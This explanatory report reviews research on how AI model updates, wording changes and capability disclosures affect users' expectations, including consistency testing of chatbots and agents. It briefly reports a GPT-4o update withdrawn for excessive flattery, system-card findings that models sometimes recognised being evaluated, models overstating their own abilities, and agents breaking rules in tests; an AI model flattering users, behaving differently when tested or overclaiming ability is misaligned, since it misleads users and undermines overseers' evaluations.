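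*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) argues that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability, in reply to the many readers who had concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. The June version often wrapped its programs in extra formatting marks, which stopped them from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, 70 per cent of the June programs passed, compared with 52 per cent of the March ones. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to supply only code.

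The prime-number result is also less alarming than it looks. The first version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 non-primes, leaving out those with small factors, and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always "not prime". Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes and still found a large drop. The two results are consistent if the March version could spot easy cases, such as even numbers, and guessed on the rest. There are examples in its logs of it spotting easy cases.

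Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that people put a lot of work into finding prompts that suit their purposes, and that knowing a capability still exists is little comfort if the old prompt no longer brings it out. On the prime-number test in March, for example, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent. In June, the same instruction made no difference, so users who had learned this trick could no longer rely on it. An update can change which wordings work reliably while leaving the model just as capable.

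Many answers can change even when the average score changes only modestly. GPT-4's score on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. These figures imply that it went from right to wrong on between 4.2 and 8.2 per cent of all the questions, and that between about 90 and 95 per cent of its right answers stayed right. Some of the changes from right to wrong were probably due to chance, since the models' settings left a little randomness in their answers.

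*ChatLog* (2023) recorded changes in both directions over the same year. ChatGPT's score for recognising emotions in text rose from 24.9 per cent in June to 28.9 in July, then fell to 25.1 in September. A user who adjusted their expectations in July would have been out of date by September.

### Changes that users complained about in 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

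GPT-5 also came with a router, a program that sends each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. The router relies partly on phrases such as "think hard about this", so two wordings of the same question could now reach different models. Altman said a fault in the router had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent on its first day, so early users may have based their impression of the new model on a temporary problem.

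Some changes that feel like model updates to users have other causes. In August and early September 2025, many people complained that answers from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company traced the decline to three infrastructure faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice. Its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September. The company denied ever reducing quality because of high demand, in an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison on his blog.

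It happened again in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning because the tool sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final answers to at most 100 words unless a task needed more, which made its code worse. Anthropic had undone or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

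The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and erratic decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but the reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Broader tests later showed that the instruction to be brief had caused a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation.

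### Complaints, attachment and measured harm

These cases make complaints harder to dismiss. In 2023, Willison thought it more likely that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off (*Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*). In April 2026, Willison wrote that the complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems", though the models themselves had not caused them. Both explanations are plausible in general. Mohanty and colleagues' participants often reported changes that had not happened, but their combined ratings still favoured the better model.

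A complaint also doesn't show what a user has lost. Some users who wanted GPT-4o back had built working routines around it and could no longer predict what they would get. Others missed its warmth and felt they had lost a companion. Altman acknowledged both groups at the time. A new model that answered every question correctly would satisfy the first group but might not help the second.

Replika, an AI companion app, shows how strong the second kind of loss can be. In 2023 the company removed erotic role play. Julian De Freitas and colleagues later found that users felt their companion had lost its identity, and that this feeling was associated with mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion. The distress matters in itself, but it is not evidence that outdated beliefs about the AI's accuracy led people to make worse decisions.

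There is little direct evidence of such decisions outside experiments. Anthropic reported a drop on one evaluation, but gave no figures for faulty code that programmers accepted or hours they lost. Mohanty and colleagues cite a physical danger from a different kind of AI. In September 2023, after Tesla updated its driver-assistance software, a car suddenly swerved towards the median at high speed and the driver had to take over. Other drivers reported similar problems. But it isn't clear how much of the danger came from what drivers had learned to expect, since such a swerve would also endanger a first-time user.

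To measure the harm properly, researchers would need to follow regular users of a model and record which answers they check and which they accept, before and after an update. A company could do this by giving the update to a random half of its users first. Anthropic has promised more gradual rollouts, which would make such a comparison possible. But during a gradual rollout, two colleagues may be using different versions without knowing it, and a prompt that works for one may fail for the other.

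### Training a new model to keep old successes

Developers can train a new model to avoid negative flips. Training normally works by reducing a loss, L, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

L_c = L + λ_c D.

D equals L in cases the old model got right, and zero in the others. A mistake on a case the old model got right therefore counts 1 + λ_c times as much as any other mistake. The developer is training for accuracy alone if λ_c is 0, and each new error counts double if it is 1.

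On the three sets of records, raising λ_c from zero at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy. Beyond roughly the middle of the range, further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. Accuracy falls because the formula gives relatively less weight to cases the old model got wrong, where a new model has the most room to improve. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one on every case, but this pushes it to copy the old model's mistakes as well as its successes. Microsoft has released an open-source library, based on the approach of *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, that lets developers compare versions and choose their own balance between compatibility and accuracy.

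This method needs cases with known answers. It also protects every old success equally, although losing one hurts a user only if they trusted the model on that case. Bansal and colleagues define a more personal standard, local compatibility, which requires the new model to be right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. An update that meets this standard is safe for that user even if it breaks many other cases. But a company with millions of users can't learn when each one trusts the model or train a separate update for each.

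Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple applied the idea to LLMs in 2024 with a method called MUSCLE. They studied models that developers adapt to a task and later rebuild on a newer base model. Even when the adaptation was repeated exactly, the new version failed in some cases that the old one had got right. MUSCLE trains a small add-on that learns from both versions. It reduced negative flips by up to 40 per cent, for example when moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2. A reduction of that size would leave between three and four of the six flips in the invented count at the start of this section.

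### Fixed versions and saved tests

A simpler remedy is to let users keep the old model. Companies that build products on LLMs can often choose a dated version, which stays the same until the developer withdraws it. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months. When a version is withdrawn, its users get all the changes made since its release at once. Maintaining many old models is also expensive for the developer. Most people who use a chatbot through its app or website can't choose a dated version.

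A fixed model doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour either, because instructions, default settings and servers also affect the answers. Programmers who connected directly to Anthropic's models avoided the three Claude Code changes of 2026. Choosing a model version fixed by date would have given little protection against the server faults of 2025.

Users can also save important prompts with acceptable answers and rerun the prompts after each update. Software engineers call this regression testing. If an update breaks 3 per cent of the prompts that used to work, a random set of 20 saved prompts has a 46 per cent chance of including at least one broken prompt, and a set of 100 has a 95 per cent chance. A small set can therefore easily miss a problem about as large as the one Anthropic found. Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner pointed out in 2023 that such tests are harder for LLMs than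 for ordinary software, partly because a single failure may be due to chance. Each prompt therefore needs several runs, which adds to the cost.

Tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to include, and large companies' tests have missed problems too. Anthropic tested its instruction to be brief for several weeks and found no decline. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. The company said afterwards that its evaluations and small-scale trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

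### Notices of change and plans made in advance

Developers often haven't told users about updates, which seems the least they could do. In 2023 Willison called the lack of release notes perhaps the biggest story in the argument over GPT-4, and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a system that changed in undocumented ways every few months. Hatherley calls the resulting problem "update opacity", meaning that users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour.

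Telling users only that a model has changed does little to solve this problem. In the second part of their study, Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in old photographs, to compare two models over two weeks. The users knew only that one was new. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. They also developed conflicting theories about how the models differed. One user decided that the new model read words written on the photographs, and some thought that the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

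More specific notices can fail too, if people don't act on them. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level, it explained the change inside the product, then added startup notices and a visible control for changing the setting. Most users kept the lower default. Some may have been content with it, but the company concluded from customers' complaints that it had made the wrong choice and restored the higher setting for everyone.

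The user in the invented count needs a list of the six flips. The developer can publish the kinds of case in which a new version does worse, but it doesn't know which of them a given user had stopped checking. Hatherley also considers regularly updated reports on a model's performance and explanations that compare versions, and concludes that each has significant limits or risks.

American regulation of medical devices requires more planning. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which changes it intends to make to a device's AI, how it will develop and test them, and what benefits and risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying for permission each time. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

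The arrangement lets manufacturers correct a device sooner while limiting surprises, but it suits products with a narrow purpose. The maker of a general chatbot could hardly list every way in which an update might alter its answers. A plan may also fail to prevent the problem that Bansal and colleagues identified. One that requires only that overall accuracy not fall would allow an update that raises a model's right answers from 80 to 90 but lowers its most careful user's from 100 to 94. To prevent this, the plan would also need a limit on negative flips, or a test with doctors who had used the old version.

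### The case for updating anyway

A frozen model keeps its old errors, and it may acquire new ones as the world changes. Hatherley gives several examples from medicine. A hospital may replace its patient records software, so that the same information reaches the model in a different form. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring different patterns of disease. Or a celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, and many more people then come in to ask about it. In each case, the unchanged model becomes less accurate, and a doctor who keeps trusting it in the same situations will be wrong more often. The chatbots that gave outdated election rules had a similar problem.

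Whether an update is worth the disruption depends partly on how long people use the new version. In the assembly-line game, a worker who accepted five new errors while learning the new rule would lose 100 cents. Since the better Marvin was worth at most 20 cents more per 100 rounds, the worker would need at least 500 more rounds to make up the loss. If the researchers had changed Marvin's errors every 75 rounds, that worker would never have caught up, even if each version had been more accurate than the last. A developer with several incompatible improvements ready might therefore do better to release them together, so users have to relearn the model only once. Faults that endanger people are an exception, because waiting leaves users exposed to them.

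## Does telling users what an AI can and cannot do correct their expectations?

Telling users where an AI fails can correct some of their expectations, mainly when they can recognise the kind of request it fails on. Trials have found gains on some tasks and none on others. No trial appears to have tested whether such information helps users anticipate uneven performance across paraphrases, and a short description probably can't do that.

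Capability disclosure means telling users what a system can do, how well it does it, and where it fails. The table lists four common forms, with invented examples.

| Form | Example | What the user should learn |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "This chatbot can make mistakes" | Any answer might be wrong |
| Average accuracy | "Right on 80 per cent of test questions" | How often to expect errors |
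| Failure description | "Often wrong about local tax rules" | Which requests need checking |
| Signal on each answer | "I'm not sure, but..." | Whether this answer needs checking |

### Warnings and design guidelines

A permanent notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may correct someone who thinks it never does. But the notice is the same for every answer, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to check. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested a disclaimer and two other measures with 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. The measures reduced overreliance on the LLM's advice, but generally did not make people better at judging when to follow it. Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" presentation likewise made people more cautious but didn't show them where the AI was weak.

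*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out 18 guidelines for designers, mostly from work at Microsoft. The first is to make clear what the system can do, and the second is to make clear how well it can do it. The researchers reduced 168 recommendations from products, articles and research papers to 20 guidelines, then to 18 after eleven team members tried them on 13 products. Then 49 design practitioners looked for examples and violations of the guidelines in 20 other products.

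That process showed that the guidelines were relevant and mostly clear to designers. It did not test whether following them gives users more accurate beliefs about a product. For example, a music service follows the second guideline when it introduces its suggestions with "we think you'll like". That wording may be enough for recommending a song, but it is little more than a general warning.

Amershi and colleagues also point out that AI systems may react to differences in lighting or noise that users don't recognise as differences. Differences in wording can have the same effect on LLMs. A designer can't easily explain a limit to users who don't notice when they have crossed it.

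### What an average leaves out

Users who know only a model's average accuracy can estimate how often it will make errors, but not on which requests. Suppose a model handles 80 of 100 requests correctly, and a user wants at least an 85 per cent chance of success before relying on it. Knowing only the average, the user wouldn't rely on it at all. If the user learns that it handles 8 of 20 tax questions and 72 of the other 80 requests correctly, they can use it for everything except tax questions, with a 90 per cent success rate.

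Users pay attention to average accuracy. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found in 2019 that people's trust depended on both the stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and that the effect of the stated accuracy could change with what they observed. But knowing the average gives users no reason to trust one answer more than another. It predicts success on individual questions with an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

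### Model cards and system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and how well it performs in different conditions. AI companies now publish system cards with their major models. These can run to more than a hundred pages, much of it about safety tests.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave participants a much shorter card for an AI that looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. It listed the AI's average accuracy as 78 per cent and people's as 72 per cent. It also gave the AI's accuracy by the number of traffic lights in the image, which was 90 per cent for more than five, 62 per cent for one to four, and 86 per cent for none.

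The breakdown was much more informative than the average but hard to use. Participants had to decide whether a photograph contained a traffic light, so they couldn't know which of these figures applied until they had solved the problem. Other rows, such as the one for daytime or overcast weather, were easier to apply, but their figures were close to the average.

System cards for LLMs have a similar limit. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, report signs that the models sometimes recognised when they were being evaluated. Users can learn from this that tests may be a poorer guide to behaviour in ordinary use, but not which of two wordings will produce a wrong answer.

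A card could at least show how much wording matters. Faghih and colleagues measured the share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in at least one wording and the share it answered correctly in every wording. If a card for GPT-4.1 gave both figures, readers could work out that wording made a difference for about half of the questions the model could answer, though they wouldn't know which questions those were.

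### Notes about weak spots

Descriptions of where an AI fails should help people more than its average accuracy, because people can use them to decide when to override it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such descriptions with 225 online participants, who tried to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and a third group saw the answers plus a note, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", on items of a kind the AI often got wrong.

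The researchers scripted the AI's answers to the 30 items each participant judged. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five in one weak category and one of five in another. For hotel reviews, the weak categories were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Participants could easily recognise both, even without the help of the note.

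People who saw the notes judged reviews and birds more accurately than people working alone, but not satellite images, which people working alone already judged correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Compared with seeing the AI's answers without notes, seeing the notes did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

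The notes clearly helped with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, but people who also saw the notes did not. On reviews, the notes made no significant difference in the categories where the AI was weak. This is surprising because there were only two possible answers, so someone who learns that the AI is right 20 per cent of the time can be right 80 per cent of the time by choosing the opposite of its answer. Participants evidently didn't do this consistently.

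The notes also had no significant effect on how helpful or trustworthy people said the AI was. A company that judged such notes by asking users how much they trusted the AI could therefore miss a change in how they used it.

### Lessons before people start

Outside an experiment, users often have to recognise a weak spot for themselves. Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach this skill through onboarding lessons, which people take before they start working with an AI. A program looked for groups of cases where people relied on the AI when they shouldn't have, or didn't when they should have. An LLM then described each group. In each lesson, participants tried an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and read the description of the example's group.

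They tested the lessons on the blurred photographs and on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, where the AI was GPT-3.5. Some participants received case-by-case advice on whether to use the AI, with or without the lessons. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
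| People with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| With AI and case-by-case advice | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| With AI, lessons and advice | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points but made no difference on exam questions. Adding advice to the lessons didn't help on either task. Everyone who worked with the AI had seen a card with its average accuracy, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding lessons to the card.

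Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons added little on exam questions because GPT-3.5 was much better than the participants and its explanations sometimes revealed its uncertainty. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, offer another explanation. A person may correctly expect the AI to fail but also be unable to answer the question, so better judgement about the AI doesn't produce more right answers.

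The researchers therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, before and after teaching these participants the descriptions from the earlier study. Judgement improved for 18 of the 20 participants. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, after a pilot with online workers produced only two usable responses out of six. No comparison group judged the questions twice without the lessons, so seeing the questions a second time may account for some of the improvement.

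The lessons also made some judgements worse. Participants' accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13 to 87 per cent on questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent on machine learning. They seem to have applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit, so a true statement about an AI's weaknesses can mislead people about the next request.

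Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding which failures are worth teaching:

- Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in a group of questions.
- The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

The groups counted here have an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of each group wrong. On school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they required, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6 per cent of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, with 11.2 per cent. These counts leave out one skill on which accuracy was zero. If this pattern holds, better models will make fewer errors, but a short list of such groups will cover a smaller share of them.

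### Ability profiles

Instead of a list of what an AI can and cannot do, users could get a forecast of whether it will handle each request. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use an LLM with written instructions to rate each question's demands on 18 scales, from 0 (none) to 5 or more (very high). The scales include logical reasoning, several fields of knowledge, and how unusual the question is.

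A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. Comparing them scale by scale shows that the model will probably fail, and that the reason is the second scale, where the question's demand is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

To make their forecasts, the researchers trained a small program on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They tested it on 15 models and 16,108 questions. Its average AUC was 0.84 when it had already seen questions from the same tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Its forecasts were much better than those based on an average score, but they were least accurate on new benchmarks, where users would need them most.

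Nature published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft's research division, puts the forecasts' accuracy at about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 version of the study, 0.88 is the AUC of the forecasts for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, not the share of forecasts that came true. GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, so always forecasting success would have been right 71 per cent of the time.

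In a test by Nicholas Carlini, people did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed. Zhou and colleagues, who cite this result, suggest that the profiles may help people predict where a model will succeed, but they didn't test this on users.

### Can models predict their own success?

A model asked what it can do may overstate its abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families estimate their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most were better than chance at predicting which ones. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

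In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine programming jobs in a row, chosen so that a model could do about half of them. They gained a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates after failures and made almost no profit. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and models that reasoned at length were no better at predicting success than those that didn't.

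Overconfidence alone would be fairly easy to correct. If a model succeeds on 60 per cent of the tasks for which it predicts 90 per cent, a developer can show users 60 instead. But if the model gives the same estimate for tasks it can and can't do, adjusting that estimate won't show users which are which. The tests used programming tasks and models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't show how well the newest models would predict their own success on questions about medicine or law.

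### How people respond to "I'm not sure"

Users respond to expressions of doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Even when the AI expressed doubt, people accepted some wrong answers.

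A hedge is useful only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a model gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and hedges on five of these and on nine of the 90 right ones. Then 5 of the 14 hedged answers are wrong, or 36 per cent, compared with 5 of the other 86, or 6 per cent. If the model hedged on all 100, users would learn no more from the hedge than from a general warning that it makes mistakes.

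Even in the helpful case, half of the wrong answers come without a hedge, and users may trust those answers more because they have learned to expect a hedge when the model is wrong. Readers' judgements improved when Steyvers and colleagues adjusted models' explanations to match the models' internal confidence.

### What European law will require

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. These must state the system's purpose, the accuracy and robustness it showed in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect either. They must also cover foreseeable risks and human oversight arrangements and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people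 and how to interpret its output.

A provider that knows its system's accuracy depends on wording would arguably have to disclose this as a known circumstance. But the provider has to inform the deployer, so a job applicant might never see the instructions the employer receives. A general chatbot also doesn't become a high-risk system just because someone asks it about a headache.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

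### When the boundary runs between two wordings

A failure description works by naming a feature that users can see, such as a tax question or a short hotel review. Paraphrases share a subject, so the subject can't distinguish the ones that fail, and Yu and colleagues found no obvious feature of wording that does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in seven of ten wordings. The ratio of errors to correct answers is 3/7, or 0.43. Stringham and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5, so the question wouldn't count as a weak spot. A developer could lower the cutoff, but the list of weak spots would then cover so many requests that it would become a general warning.

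Ability profiles have much the same problem. Two plain paraphrases, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", require the same knowledge and reasoning, so they should receive nearly the same ratings and the same forecast, even if the model gets one right and the other wrong. The ratings might differ if one version is long or convoluted, because it requires more reading comprehension.

A signal on each answer has a better chance of correcting users' expectations, because the model can produce it from the exact words the user typed. If the right answer is only slightly more probable than a wrong one, a warning of low confidence could appear with either wording of a question. The warning would fail if one wording made the model confident of a wrong answer. Neither Barkan and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues reworded their questions, so it isn't known how often that happens.

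Developers could also disclose that the boundary exists without specifying where it lies. A notice for GPT-4.1 could explain that two people who ask the same obscure factual question in their own words will get answers of different quality about one time in seven. It could advise users to check such answers against another source, since a model may repeat the same mistake in every wording. This would correct the belief that a good answer to one wording means a good answer to every other, but users would have more checking to do.

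Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how good the AI is and what is at stake. In Gans's economic model, information about where an AI is reliable is less valuable once the AI is good enough to use everywhere. Someone choosing a film could reasonably ignore a notice that rewording a question may change the answer, but someone asking about a sudden headache should take it seriously.

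## Can testing and training make one good answer a reliable sign of the next?

Testing can show how safely users can generalise from one good answer, at least across the kinds of wording tested. Training has made some small models more consistent, but the gains are uneven, and careless training can produce a model that is consistently wrong. Having a model paraphrase a question before answering can lead to more wrong answers.

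### Testing a council's chatbot

Behavioural consistency testing checks whether a system's answers stay the same when only the wording of the question changes. Suppose a town council wants to test a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection, parking permits and appeals against parking fines.

Staff start with real messages from residents' emails and the website's search box, and remove personal details. They group the messages by question and write down the correct answer to each from the council's rules. "How long have I got to appeal a parking ticket?" belongs with "got a fine, how many days to fight it". "My ticket came three weeks ago, can I still appeal?" needs its own group, because the answer is yes or no.

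Some questions will have too few real wordings, so staff ask an LLM to write more and then read the results. Yu and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models tended to return near-copies of the original, which test very little, while some other models varied the wording more but strayed from the original meaning. A paraphrase can also make a question easier. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of the LLM's versions names Paris, so the model being tested no longer has to work out which city the question means.

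The council ends up with 200 questions in ten wordings each. It runs every wording three times on the chatbot's normal settings, for 6,000 answers in total. The repeats help separate the effect of wording from chance. Suppose 3 of the 30 answers about the appeal deadline are wrong. If errors fell at random, all three would come from the same wording only about once in 400 cases, so if they do, the wording probably caused them. The council therefore counts a wording as right when at least two of its three answers are right, and reports scattered errors separately.

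Staff mark each answer as right, wrong or declined. A resident who gets no answer can phone the council, but one who gets the wrong deadline may miss the real one. In this example the chatbot never declines. The table gives the invented results as percentages, except for the number of questions. The last column shows the minimum share of questions that the council requires the chatbot to get right in every wording.

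| Topic | Questions | Average accuracy | Right in every wording | Council's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish collection | 100 | 98 | 92 | 80 |
| Parking permits | 60 | 96 | 85 | 80 |
| Appeals against fines | 40 | 95 | 70 | 95 |

The chatbot's average accuracy is about the same on every topic, but 12 of the 40 questions about appeals have at least one wording that it usually gets wrong. A resident who uses such a wording will probably get the same wrong answer if they repeat the question.

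The council sets a higher minimum for appeals because mistakes about them cost more. If a wrong answer about an appeal costs a resident £100 on average and an answer from staff costs £3, the chatbot is worth using only if it is wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. It is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so the council sends those questions to staff. A wrong answer about rubbish might cost £5, so the chatbot is easily good enough for those questions.

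### Invariance tests

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought this kind of test to language software in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*. They borrowed the idea from software engineers, who often check what a program does without looking at its code. CheckList is a method and a free tool for writing three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test checks simple cases with known answers, such as whether a program recognises "The food is not poor" as something other than a complaint.
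- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a typo.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the answer a particular way. Adding an insult to a tweet, for example, shouldn't make it more positive.

Invariance tests don't require the tester to know the correct answers, because the tester only compares the program's output before and after the change. A company can therefore run them on any messages it has, including ones nobody has graded.

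The researchers tried CheckList on programs that companies were already selling. Google's tool for classifying text as positive or negative changed its answer in 20.8 per cent of tests when they replaced one place name with another, and in 10.2 per cent when they swapped two neighbouring letters. They also tested two programs, built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. A buyer who saw only the benchmark scores, 91.1 and 91.3 per cent, would have had no reason to prefer either program. But when the second question was a paraphrase of the first, the BERT program failed to recognise it 69 per cent of the time and the RoBERTa program 25 per cent.

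In a trial, developers of language software who used CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs. The programs of 2020 were much weaker than today's models, but the method doesn't depend on how a program works, so it transfers easily to LLMs.

### What a consistency test can miss

If the council's chatbot gave the appeal deadline as 14 days for all ten wordings of the question when the rule was 28, it would pass an invariance test. The council would catch the error because staff wrote down the correct answers first, unless their list was also wrong or the rule had changed since they wrote it.

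Testers can also miss wordings that people use. If 5 per cent of residents write in a certain way, a random sample of ten messages has a 60 per cent chance of including none of theirs. Those residents may be writing in a second language or may not know the official terms. The council can reduce this risk by deliberately collecting messages from them, for example at a library or an advice centre.

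Most paraphrase tests also stop after one message. In a real conversation, people add details, misread the reply and ask again, as Bean and colleagues' participants did with their medical cases. Rabanser and colleagues partly test this in their customer-service tasks, where they tell an LLM to play the customer and keep the same casual style throughout the conversation. But the LLM has written instructions specifying the customer's request, and many real customers are less clear about what they want.

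### Testing systems that carry out tasks

Inconsistency can do more harm when an AI system acts for its user, because the system may book the wrong flight before anyone has read its answer. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The models were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

The agents did 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They tried each task five times with the original instructions. The researchers also gave them five paraphrases, which an LLM wrote to resemble hurried typing, with abbreviations and typos. The twelve measures fall into four groups.

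| Group | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, took similar steps and cost about the same | Outcomes still varied between runs, even for the newest models |
| Robustness | How well accuracy held up after tool faults, changes in data format and paraphrased instructions | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but not all coped with paraphrases |
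| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results | Average confidence became more accurate, but agents improved at identifying their own failures only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how seriously | Newer models broke fewer rules |

Paraphrasing did little harm to most of the leading models on the airline tasks, but it sharply lowered the accuracy of several on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few possible actions, so a slight misreading rarely changes what it does. An agent searching the web may follow a different trail from the start and drift further from the answer at each step. A user who learns on an airline's website that wording doesn't matter could therefore wrongly expect the same when the model does research.

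Some of the drop on GAIA may come from faulty paraphrases. The researchers told the LLM to keep all the original information, and they removed very short outputs, but they report no separate check of meaning like the one Faghih and colleagues used.

They mainly conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. This depends partly on what they included in the overall score. It counts resistance to tool faults and format changes, where most models were already near the maximum and had little room to improve. It also counts variation in the cost of a task, which affects a company's budget but not whether the result is right. The low consistency of outcomes is stronger evidence because it concerns the result itself and appeared in every model.

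Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also always consistent, but they argue that no current model is close to perfect on realistic tasks, so greater capability does not yet guarantee reliability. They also argue that agents should have to be more reliable the more independently they act. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it issues refunds by itself.

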